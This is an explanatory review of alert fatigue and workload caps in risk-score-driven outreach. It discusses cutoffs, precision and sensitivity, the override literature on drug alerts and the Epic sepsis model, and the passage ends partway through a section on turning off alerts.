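# Alert fatigue and workload caps in algorithmic outreach: how limited capacity affects whether staff act on risk scores

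## How a risk score becomes a daily workload

Hospitals, universities and county governments keep records on far more people than their staff could call or visit, and many now use statistical models to choose whom to attend to first. These models use a person's records to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely that person is to have a given event within a set period. The event might be death within a year of a hospital admission, or a return to jail. Algorithmic outreach means using these scores to decide whom staff will review, call or visit.

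A risk score is useful only if someone sees it, decides to spend time on it, finds the person and has something useful to offer. Far more people have worrying scores than staff have time to contact, so somebody must also decide how many names to send. If the list is long, staff will leave many names untouched, but if it is short, nobody will contact some of the people who are about to have the event the score predicts. Debates about alert fatigue and workload caps are mostly about how long the list should be and why staff leave so many scores unused.

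### From records to a phone call

In Johnson County, Kansas, most people who receive a risk score are filtered out before outreach begins. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the county links records every month from its jail, police, ambulance service, health department and mental health centre. A model then scores about 27,000 people who left jail in the past three years on their risk of returning within a year. About 8,000 of them live in the county and have some recorded sign of mental health need, which the outreach team requires, and the team can take on 100 of these people a month.

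Programmes usually reduce thousands of scores to a hundred names with a cutoff, the score or rank above which the system flags a person. The cutoff can be a level of risk, such as 20%, so that the number of names changes with the population. It can also be a rank, which produces a top-k list of the k people with the highest scores. Rodolfa and colleagues compared their candidate models on the top 100 because the team's capacity, the number of people staff can review or contact in a given period, was 100 a month. In the field trial, they drew names from high, middle and low scores to learn whom outreach helped. Other programmes express capacity as a percentage. *A quantitative model to ensure capacity sufficient for timely access to care* (2023) defines it as the time a remote-monitoring team has, divided by the time it would need to review and contact every patient the system flags.

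A workload cap is a fixed limit, based on staff capacity, on the alerts or names that staff receive in a given period. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) come close to such a cap by setting the cutoff for a hospital alert according to the share of admissions for which doctors have time. If that share is 10%, the cutoff is the 90th percentile of predicted risk. Months with more admissions would still bring more alerts, so a strict cap also needs a limit on the number of alerts.

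*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) works through the numbers for an imaginary intensive care unit with 20 beds. The system recalculates every patient's score six times a day, so it has 120 chances to send an alert. If it alerts on 5% of them, staff get six alerts a day, and if one in five is right, about five are false alarms. Suppose staff will tolerate two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be right. A cap can limit alerts to the necessary 1.7% of scores, but the model has to be accurate enough for at least a third of those alerts to be right.

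People go on dropping out after the list reaches staff. A nurse may read the record and decide against a call. Some people in Johnson County had no current contact details, and others refused. *Engagement and Retention in Precision Public Health* (Macon, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) reports on recruitment for two American trials on smoking and lung cancer screening. The trials had no risk-score list, but their staff did try to reach people they had picked out of health records. They approached 24,366 patients by letter, phone and online portal, and offered $140 or $150 for taking part. A little under half responded, including those who said no. Automated texts drew far fewer responses in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Virtual Transitional Care Intervention* (2025), which describes a follow-up service for people leaving emergency departments. There, 97% did not respond, and 29,100 messages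 led to 168 completed visits.

Patients may also get no help even after staff have reviewed their cases. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, mention a hospital readmission model for which staff could offer help to only about a quarter of the flagged patients, because they lacked resources and had no specific action to take.

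Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, call the whole sequence an operational funnel and add that people whom nobody flagged also turn up. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60% chance if prompted. Prompting the 40 at highest risk brings about 30 requests, 24 from those 40 and 6 from the rest. A service with 40 places then has ten left empty. A service with 10 places turns 20 people away, and if it fills its places at random, some low-risk people take places from high-risk ones. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with a model that ranks people equally well in both cases, the service with 40 places does best by prompting 60 people and the service with 10 places by prompting 30.

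### Alerts about people in the room, lists of people who are elsewhere

An alert is a message about one person that a system sends to a staff member when a rule or score triggers it. Often the clinician is already seeing that person. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinics where reminders about vaccines and cancer screening usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they answer it. Users can ignore a passive display, such as a score on a dashboard. Amusa and colleagues note that passive displays interrupt less but that staff may also see them less. An override is an alert that the user dismisses without taking the requested action.

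An outreach list is a ranked or capped list of people for staff to contact in a given period. The idea is older than machine learning. *Ability to Generate Patient Registries Among Practices* (2009) contrasts the traditional doctor, who reviews one patient's record at a time, with one who looks at all patients with a given diagnosis at once. The response rate is the share of alerts or listed people for which staff take the requested action.

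The most important difference between an alert and outreach is where the person is. Rodolfa and colleagues found that only 10 of the 100 people with the highest scores in January 2019 had any contact with the county's mental health centre in the following month. An alert that appeared only when someone came to the centre could have flagged at most those 10. Staff would have had to go and find the other 90.

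*"Lock to Live" for firearm and medication safety* allows a small comparison between messages from a health system and referrals from clinicians. The health system sent messages about an online safety tool to 2,729 adults identified from health records, and between under 1% and 11% of them visited the site, depending on the kind of message. In a separate pilot, clinicians referred 14 of their own patients, and all 14 visited. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two routes, and 14 is a very small sample. Only three of the nine clinicians in the pilot referred anyone, so the personal route also had a large drop-off, but among clinicians rather than patients.

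*Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback* (2019) reports a much bigger randomised trial in 269 primary care centres in Catalonia. All the centres received monthly feedback on how well they followed clinical recommendations. In 132 of them, staff also saw on-screen reminders for ten conditions during consultations, and they resolved outstanding items at a rate about a fifth higher than staff in the other centres. The way a prompt is delivered can evidently change what staff do about it.

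Findings about pop-up alerts cannot be applied to call lists without further evidence. Ancker and colleagues cite published override rates of 49% to 96%, but these come from alerts inside clinical software. A clinician can dismiss a pop-up with a click, and may well have a good reason, such as having dealt with the matter last week. A person on a call list may go uncalled only because the month ended. A monthly list of 100 names also does not interrupt consultations, and interruption is a large part of what people dislike about alerts.

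### What moves when the cutoff moves

Two measures describe how good a set of flags is. Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. Sensitivity (recall) is the share of people who have the event whom the system flagged.

This example uses invented, round numbers. A service has 10,000 clients, and 200 of them will have the event, such as an emergency hospital admission. The team can call 100 people a month. The model ranks everyone by risk, and the 200 events are distributed across the ranking as follows.

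| Group, by risk score | People | Events | Share of the group with the event | Share of all 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| Next 400 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 30% |
| Top 500 (the two groups above together) | 500 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 100 | about 1% | 50% |

Flagging the 500 people with the highest risk scores gives a precision of 20% and a sensitivity of 50%. Flagging only the top 100 raises precision to 40% but lowers sensitivity to 20%, because it leaves out 400 people, 60 of whom will have the event. Their 15% event rate is far below the 40% in the top 100 but still far above the population average of 2%.

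Raising the cutoff on a risk score reduces the number of alerts and usually raises their precision. If a hospital does this and staff begin to answer a larger share of the alerts, they may be responding to the smaller number or to the higher precision, and the hospital cannot tell which from the response rate alone.

The response rate can also rise when staff behaviour has not changed. If the team in the example makes 100 calls, its response rate is 20% with a list of 500 names and 100% with a list of 100. The shorter list may change who gets called, though. If callers pick from the 500 names without regard to rank, their 100 calls will go to about 20 people who will have the event, compared with 40 if they start at the top. A cap of 100 names forces them to start at the top, but it also hides the next 400 people, 60 of whom will have the event.

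Real models show the same trade-off. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* (2026) ranks 4,359 student cases by the risk of withdrawing from a course. A list of the top 10% has 435 names, with 83% precision and 32% sensitivity. A list of the top 30% has 1,307 names, with 55% precision and 63% sensitivity. By subtraction, about half of the second tenth and about a third of the third tenth withdrew, so the students added by the longer list were less likely to withdraw than those in the top tenth, but many still did.

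The number of patients staff must flag to catch a given share of events varies from place to place, even with the same model. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tests a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive care patients. In one database, flagging 10 in 100 patients captured 52% of the deaths at a precision of 55%, while capturing 90% meant flagging 37 in 100 at a precision of 26%. In a second database, flagging 10 in 100 captured only 34% of the deaths at a precision of 32%, and capturing 90% would have meant flagging three in four patients. A team that copies a cutoff from another hospital should not expect the same precision.

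A list can also have high precision but very low sensitivity. In Johnson County's test on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail within the year, 4.8 times the rate for the whole scored group. That implies that about 17% of the group, or roughly 4,600 of 27,000 people, returned to jail. By this rough estimate, the top 100 included under 2% of the people who returned.

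Clinical teams at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto see estimates of alert volume and accuracy before they choose a cutoff. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example for a model of mortality risk. One cutoff produces about 7 alerts a month at a precision of 54% and a sensitivity of 19%, while another produces about 49 a month at 31% and 75%. They recommend a different cutoff if the team cannot respond to 49 alerts. They also suggest that the patient's usual team could handle the larger number by screening the alerts before asking for a palliative care specialist. This spares the specialist the screening, but the usual team has to read seven times as many alerts as it would with the first cutoff.

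Reducing alert volume by raising the cutoff improves precision only if higher scores go with higher risk. Real-time systems also have other controls over volume. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026), on children in intensive care, varies how often the system recalculates the score (every 1, 2 or 12 hours) and how long it withholds further alerts about a child after sending one (0, 12 or 24 hours). Withholding alerts for longer reduces their number without changing the cutoff, so the remaining alerts are not necessarily more precise.

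### Believing a score and acting on it

Trust here means a staff member's belief that a score is worth acting on, which is separate from whether they act on it. The distinction comes from research on pilots and machine operators. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In one of their cases, which closely fits outreach, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but does not have the time. Conversely, a nurse may think little of a score and still call every flagged patient because the protocol requires it.

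Later writers on clinical models often conflate a loss of trust with a fall in response. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, warn that too many false alarms make clinicians both trust a system less and respond to it less. These two claims need different evidence. Software logs can show a fall in response, but researchers have to ask staff to learn about trust. Most studies have the logs, but few have asked the staff.

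Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it pointed to. These logged clicks don't show whether the patient got the vaccine or what the clinician thought of the reminder.

Alert fatigue is a fall in staff response to alerts, attributed to the number or poor quality of earlier ones. Researchers can observe the fall, but the attribution is a hypothesis about its cause. Ancker and colleagues call the concept poorly defined and distinguish two mechanisms that might explain it. Cognitive overload occurs when staff face more information than they have the time or attention to sort. Desensitisation occurs when staff grow used to an alert after seeing it repeatedly and respond to it less and less.

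### Four views of the unused score

People who study or run these programmes explain unused scores in four ways, and many of them hold more than one. The fatigue view is that the number of alerts wears staff down, so a workload cap helps them pay attention to the alerts that remain. The information view is that staff ignore alerts that contain little they can use, so a cap helps only to the extent that it removes those alerts. The staff-time view is that staff run out of hours, whatever they think of the model, and a cap limits the list to what they can finish. The need view is that the number of people who stand to benefit should set the cutoff, and that a cap based on current staffing hides the people the service is failing to reach.

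## The view that too many alerts wear staff down

According to the fatigue view, the number of alerts is itself a cause of low response. Every alert takes some attention, because staff have to read or at least recognise it before they can dismiss it. As alerts multiply, staff save effort by dismissing them on sight, including important ones. In its strict form, the view applies even if every alert is useful. If this view is right, sending fewer alerts could let staff help more patients, even though some people at risk would no longer trigger an alert.

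A nurse worn down by alerts makes worse decisions about the ones she opens. This is different from running out of time, when she leaves the last names on the list untouched but handles the earlier ones as well as ever.

### From a hospital's complaints to a theory of accidents

The medical term "alert fatigue" derives from "alarm fatigue", which researchers had observed in aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common, according to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*. Much of the early medical evidence comes from drug prescribing. In 2003 Heleen van der Sijs, a hospital pharmacist, was leading the introduction of electronic prescribing at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Doctors complained to her that the software produced too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often confirmed their orders without reading them, as she recounts in her doctoral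 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009).

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts, the range that Ancker and colleagues later cited, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

The review explained these overrides with psychologist James Reason's model of accidents in complex systems, in which an accident happens when several weaknesses line up. The person at the end of the chain commits an active failure, such as a slip or a broken rule. Error-producing conditions in the task, the team or the surroundings make that failure more likely. Latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers unintentionally created earlier, underlie the error-producing conditions.

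Prescribing software that warns too readily, words its warnings badly or interrupts needlessly can leave doctors tired and unmotivated. They then ignore alerts, misread them or click the wrong option. Too little training also makes these errors more likely, as does assuming that a pharmacist will catch them. Because alert fatigue results from these underlying conditions and then leads to errors, van der Sijs and colleagues wanted hospitals to start with the software and the organisation of work.

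The review's figures only partly support the fatigue view. In one hospital, overrides of drug allergy alerts rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years, which fits this view. But the review doesn't report how many alerts that hospital sent, so the rise could also reflect worse alerts. The reviewers also saw no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, though they had few studies to compare. In the table van der Sijs reprints, one system sent alerts on 30% of orders and doctors overrode 55% of the alerts, while another sent alerts on 14% of orders and doctors overrode 94%.

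### Overload and desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues separate the two mechanisms behind the term because they lead to different predictions and different remedies.

Cognitive overload depends on how much a person has to sort through at the time. If overload is the cause, staff should respond less often when they have more patients, more complicated patients or more alerts per visit, and more often again when the load falls. The remedy is to remove uninformative alerts or reduce the amount or complexity of the work. Some of the best evidence for overload comes from a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which doctors inappropriately overrode more alerts when more non-critical alerts arrived at the same time.

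Nurses' own accounts fit this view. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, an interview study, describes overload as a state that nurses move into and out of. New nurses struggle because they know too little about critical care to deal with the alarms quickly. With experience and help from colleagues they can keep up, but they become overloaded if that support falls short. Whether they keep up also depends on patients' conditions, staffing and their own health. A workload cap that suits a full team of experienced nurses may therefore be too high for a short-handed night shift.

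Desensitisation depends on how often a person has seen an alert before, so response should be highest soon after launch and then fade, even if the daily number of alerts never changes. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which response to alerts prompting clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. That looks like desensitisation, although response could also have fallen because clinicians had already asked their most suitable patients. In Ancker and colleagues' own clinics, response to newly launched reminders did not fade in this way.

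If desensitisation is the problem, the remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look so that staff notice them again. A workload cap would help less with desensitisation than with overload, because even a limit of two alerts a day allows more than 700 a year, which is enough for staff to get used to them.

The distinction between overload and repetition matters for outreach lists too. A caller facing 500 names may be overloaded on the first morning, and a cap would help immediately. If the same 40 names top the list every month, the caller may stop noticing them even though the list is short. It would then be better for the service to temporarily leave out names that staff have recently reviewed.

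### Alerts on wards with wearable monitors

The most extensive recent account of how alert burden affects staff concerns wearable devices, mostly patches and wristbands, that continuously measure hospital patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies, 48 of which dealt with alerts. It classed the effects as negative in 30 of these, positive in 14 and mixed in four.

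In the negative studies, large numbers of false or unhelpful alerts interrupted staff and added to their work. Some staff began to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Some wards switched alarms off or avoided using them because nurses had been unable to keep up in the past. Several studies also linked noisy readings and frequent false alarms to poorer clinical decisions. The fatigue view predicts this pattern, since it holds that useless alerts make staff less likely to act on useful ones.

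In the positive studies, wards managed their alerts by adjusting the cutoffs, averaging readings over a period, or sending an alert only if a reading stayed abnormal for some time. These changes sometimes cut the number of alerts by more than 90%, and staff reported less fatigue and found the systems easier to use.

That improvement is hard to attribute to lower volume alone. Delaying an alert until a reading has stayed abnormal filters out brief errors, such as those caused by a patient moving, so staff get fewer alerts and a larger share of them are real. Shaw and colleagues blame badly managed systems that produce too many low-value signals, an explanation that involves both the number of alerts and their quality. They did not grade the quality of the studies, nearly a third of which were pilots. Their count of 30 negative studies shows that the complaint is common but does not measure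 how much response would rise if a ward halved its alerts.

The review also reports some evidence that staff trusted alerts less when they found them inaccurate, excessive or disruptive, and more when a system visibly reduced false alarms. So the number of alerts may affect whether staff believe them as well as whether they act on them, but in these studies too, high alert volume usually occurred alongside errors.

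### Setting an alert budget before building the model

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before developers train a model. The budget sets how many alerts the team will accept and how many of them must be worth acting on. Developers often work in the opposite order, training a model first and then choosing a cutoff based on its performance. In the paper's imaginary 20-bed intensive care unit, which has 120 scorings a day, reducing the budget from six alerts a day to two cuts the alert rate from 5% of scorings to about 1.7%.

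When only 1.7% of scorings can trigger an alert, the developers need a model that puts as many deteriorating patients as possible into that 1.7%, rather than one that ranks patients well across the whole range of risk. The paper suggests that this will usually favour a system that doesn't issue an alert when its prediction is uncertain.

By the same numbers, the cap also removes nearly half of the useful alerts. Six alerts a day at a precision of 20% include 1.2 worth acting on, while two a day at a precision of one in three, the lowest the unit would accept, include about 0.67. To make up for the loss, staff must act on a larger share of the useful alerts that remain.

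If staff respond to useful and useless alerts at the same rate, their response rate would have to be 1.8 times as high under the cap for them to act on as many useful alerts as before. A unit with a response rate of 40% would need to reach 72%. A unit that already responded to more than 56% of alerts could not make up the loss even by responding to every one. A better model with a precision of 60% would avoid the loss, because two alerts a day would still include 1.2 useful ones.

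A cut this deep is therefore easiest to justify where staff are ignoring most of their alerts. The paper does not measure how response changes with volume, and its authors describe their numbers as illustrations, not recommendations. They expect the right budget to vary with staffing, workload, the urgency of the event and the harm from missing it, and they want each unit to test its budget and revise it with experience.

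Supporters of this view cite an evaluation of a sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert was not confirmed by then. This supports the idea that a prompt response matters. But because the evaluation compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, it cannot show that staff respond more quickly when they receive fewer alerts.

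### Nobody has agreed how to measure fatigue

The main weakness of the fatigue view is that researchers rarely say what would count as fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for the definitions researchers use in practice. They examined 22 systematic reviews, expecting to find definitions there because such reviews have to state their criteria. Only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, had an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

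Measuring fatigue by the number of alerts makes the argument circular. More alerts then cause more fatigue by definition, and a hospital that halves its alerts has halved its fatigue even if its staff behave exactly as before.

Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but an override rate alone cannot show fatigue. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts call for action. One doctor acts on exactly those 30 and overrides the other 70. A second doctor overrides 70 at random, and so acts on only about nine of the 30 that matter. Both have an override rate of 70%, but only the second has a problem. Telling them apart requires judging whether each response was right for the patient, and only three of the 22 reviews reported anything of that kind.

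Ray and colleagues show how override rates can mislead, citing a study in which doctors made more inappropriate overrides on drug interaction alerts than on any other type, though this was not the type they overrode most often. They reason that worn-down doctors would dismiss every type at a similar rate. These doctors were being selective, so they may have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have been unclear. Clearer wording might then help more than cutting alerts, which could hide real dangers. The reasoning is plausible but not decisive, because a tired doctor may still recognise a few types on sight.

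Incomplete logs also make it hard to tell how many alerts doctors see and how often they override them. The Rotterdam software recorded an alert only if the doctor overrode it, and it recorded an override on 20% of orders. Van der Sijs points out that this figure could come from alerts on 22% of orders with 90% overridden, or from alerts on 44% with 45% overridden. Doctors would heed far more alerts in the second case. Researchers had to watch doctors at work to learn the true rates on the internal medicine wards, where they found alerts on 34% of orders and an override rate of 91%.

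Asking staff how they feel also can't show conclusively whether alerts wear them down. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. These clinicians would score low on a fatigue questionnaire while still overriding a large share of alerts.

Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences on how staff respond. A hospital would record how often staff responded appropriately, either by acting on an alert or by rightly overriding it, and track that rate over time, adjusting for factors such as seasonal pressure. Nobody has yet tested this definition. Ray and colleagues suggest next checking whether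 such falls accompany more alerts, less relevant alerts, overload, desensitisation or distrust.

The definition would exclude much of what people now call alert fatigue, including any high override rate without a baseline. It also fits desensitisation better than overload, because an overloaded team may respond badly from the first day and never show a decline. If an outreach service's callers reach fewer of the right people in March than in January, the service would also need to know how many hours they had for calls in each month before it could blame the length of the list.

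## The view that staff ignore alerts that tell them little

According to the information view, many response rates are low because staff learn how useful a system's alerts are and respond accordingly. A doctor who acts on the 30 alerts in 100 that call for action, and overrides the other 70, is doing her job well. On this view, a hospital that wants more responses should send better alerts, and a workload cap helps only if it removes names that weren't worth acting on. The review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, fits this view better than it fits the fatigue view.

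### When an alert is worth acting on

The argument rests on a simple decision rule. Suppose that acting on an alert costs C, in staff time or in side effects for the patient, whether or not the alert is right. If the person was going to have the event, acting brings a benefit B, and otherwise it brings nothing. If p is the probability of the event, the expected benefit is p × B, and staff should act when

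p × B > C, which is the same as p > C / B.

The ratio C / B is the break-even probability. If the benefit is worth four times the cost, the break-even probability is 25%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, the 100 people with the highest scores had a 40% chance of the event and the next 400 had a 15% chance. Calling the first 100 uses 100 units and brings 40 × 4 = 160, a gain of 60. Calling the next 400 uses 400 units and brings 60 × 4 = 240, a loss of 160. A caller using this model therefore does best by phoning only the top 100, even though her response rate on a list of 500 is then only 20%.

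If she instead gets the same 500 names in alphabetical order, without scores, she cannot tell the 40% group from the 15% group. The average chance of the event is 20%, which is below break-even, so by the rule she should call nobody, including the 100 people worth calling. Limiting the list to those 100 would solve this problem, but so would printing the scores next to the names.

People can reasonably disagree about every number in the rule. If the benefit of acting is ten times the burden, the break-even probability falls to 10% and all 500 people are worth calling. The burden depends on the action, since opening a record takes a minute while antibiotics can harm a patient who doesn't need them. The benefit should also exclude anything that would have happened anyway. If a doctor has already started treatment, an alert about the same illness doesn't help, even though it is correct. Precision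 still counts that alert as correct, so it tends to overstate how much staff gain from an alert.

### False alarms in the laboratory

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 university students work on computer tasks while alarms of varying urgency went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

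This is good evidence that response follows precision, but it doesn't show that the students responded sensibly. Suppose again that answering a true alarm brings four units of benefit, that answering any alarm takes one unit of effort, and that staff can't tell the alarms apart. If 75 of 100 alarms are true, answering all of them yields a net gain of 200 units. Someone who matches their response rate to the share of true alarms answers 75, of which about 56 are true, so they gain only 150 units and ignore 19 real events. Urgency also changed the students' response rates only modestly, although under the rule a larger benefit should matter as much as a higher probability. Simulated alarms put little at stake, and a nurse can look at the patient to help judge whether an alarm is real, so hospital staff may not match as exactly, even if they also respond more often when more alarms are true.

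*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) also found that people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. Its results pointed to two kinds of trust. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer treats these as two kinds of response, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning. Reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, means assuming that all is well when it gives none. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance. A hospital that raises its cutoff will have fewer false alarms and more missed events, so its staff may respond to a larger share of alerts and also make more checks on patients on their own initiative, which the response rate doesn't count.

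In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 22 studies of imperfect automation and found that people and machines performed better together as the machine became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability, people needed disproportionate effort to make up for its errors. Reliability here covers missed events as well as false alarms, so 70% isn't a target for precision.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that high precision is hard to reach when the event is rare. For example, an alarm might catch 80% of events and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. If 20 people in 1,000 have the event, the alarm flags 16 of them and 49 others, a precision of 25%. If 20 in 10,000 have it, the alarm flags 16 of them and 499 others, and precision falls to 3%.

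Hospital alerts often predict events in the next few hours, which are rare, while many outreach lists predict events over a year. Most of the people at the top of Johnson County's ranking returned to jail, so if callers don't contact people ranked that high, false alarms are unlikely to be the reason.

### A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a system that produces many alerts with low precision. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

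Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 with sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At a cutoff of 6, the model would flag 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still miss 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

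The figures look worse without the patients whom doctors were already treating. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about one in 38 flagged hospitalisations, so by the break-even rule, catching one such patient must be worth at least 38 checks. Sepsis is deadly enough that this could well be true if each check is a quick look at the record, but it is much less likely if each is a full work-up. Wong, Otles and colleagues warned of alert fatigue, but they inferred it from the model's performance and did not measure whether staff ignored the alerts.

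Some of the dispute is about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define the disease. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* instead compares the model with an older set of warning signs (SIRS) and claims that the model identified more patients correctly with fewer alerts.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in Houston, nearly a third of visits with an alert involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only sepsis within six hours, precision was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Many of these alerts identified the right patient but gave the doctor no advance warning.

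Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it reported that 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems. With cutoffs chosen to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one. When the new version was right, it alerted a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered tests or antibiotics, depending on the health system. These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because the alerts were live and could have prompted some of the orders the researchers used to identify sepsis.

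Precision drops again when researchers count individual scores instead of patients. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. The last column of the table is also the break-even ratio, which is how many times greater the benefit must be than the burden of one check.

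| Version and place | What counts as a correct flag | Precision | Checks per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan | Sepsis during the stay | 12% | 8 |
| First, Michigan | Sepsis without timely antibiotics | 2.6% | 38 |
| Second, four health systems | Sepsis during the stay | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Second, four health systems | Sepsis within 12 hours of a score | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Second, Boston area | Sepsis during the stay | 14.5% | 7 |
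| Second, Boston area | Sepsis within 8 hours of a score | 4% | 25 |

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave precision low. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting also made the alerts less informative. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score for telling apart patients who would and wouldn't soon have sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to the mute blocking correct alerts, since patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm earlier. Muting would therefore help if staff ignore alerts because there are too many, but make matters worse if they ignore them because the alerts tell them little.

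The University of Michigan switched off the first version's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients and made the model less accurate.

 

The same study adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff and beds. The nurses' complaint could have had either cause.

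### Judging whether the overrides were right

If staff dismiss alerts for good reasons, experts who review the records should agree with most of the dismissals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of drug alerts. Across these studies, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

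The type of alert accounts for some of that range. Reviewers approved 63% to 100% of overrides of drug allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For warnings that a drug or dose might not suit a patient's kidneys, they approved 27% to 88%. For drug interaction alerts, they approved 0% to 95%, a range too wide to support any general claim about how well doctors judge interactions. Each research team wrote its own criteria, and some accepted a doctor's stated plan to monitor the patient if the records and guidelines supported it.

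*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Reviewers of a small sample found that allergy alerts were among those most often overridden inappropriately.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts that remained. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The inappropriate overrides included some for drug combinations that can damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

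An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the warning. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found that many of the override reasons doctors could choose described a step they would take later, such as lowering the dose or ordering a test. The software logs an override in these cases even if the doctor follows the advice a minute later. Many other reasons described the alert as inaccurate.

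### Why hospitals can't simply switch off the bad alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that staff find useless. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) tried to find out which alerts a Dutch hospital could safely turn off. They picked 24 drug interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of all interaction alert overrides in a month, and showed them to 18 doctors and six pharmacists.

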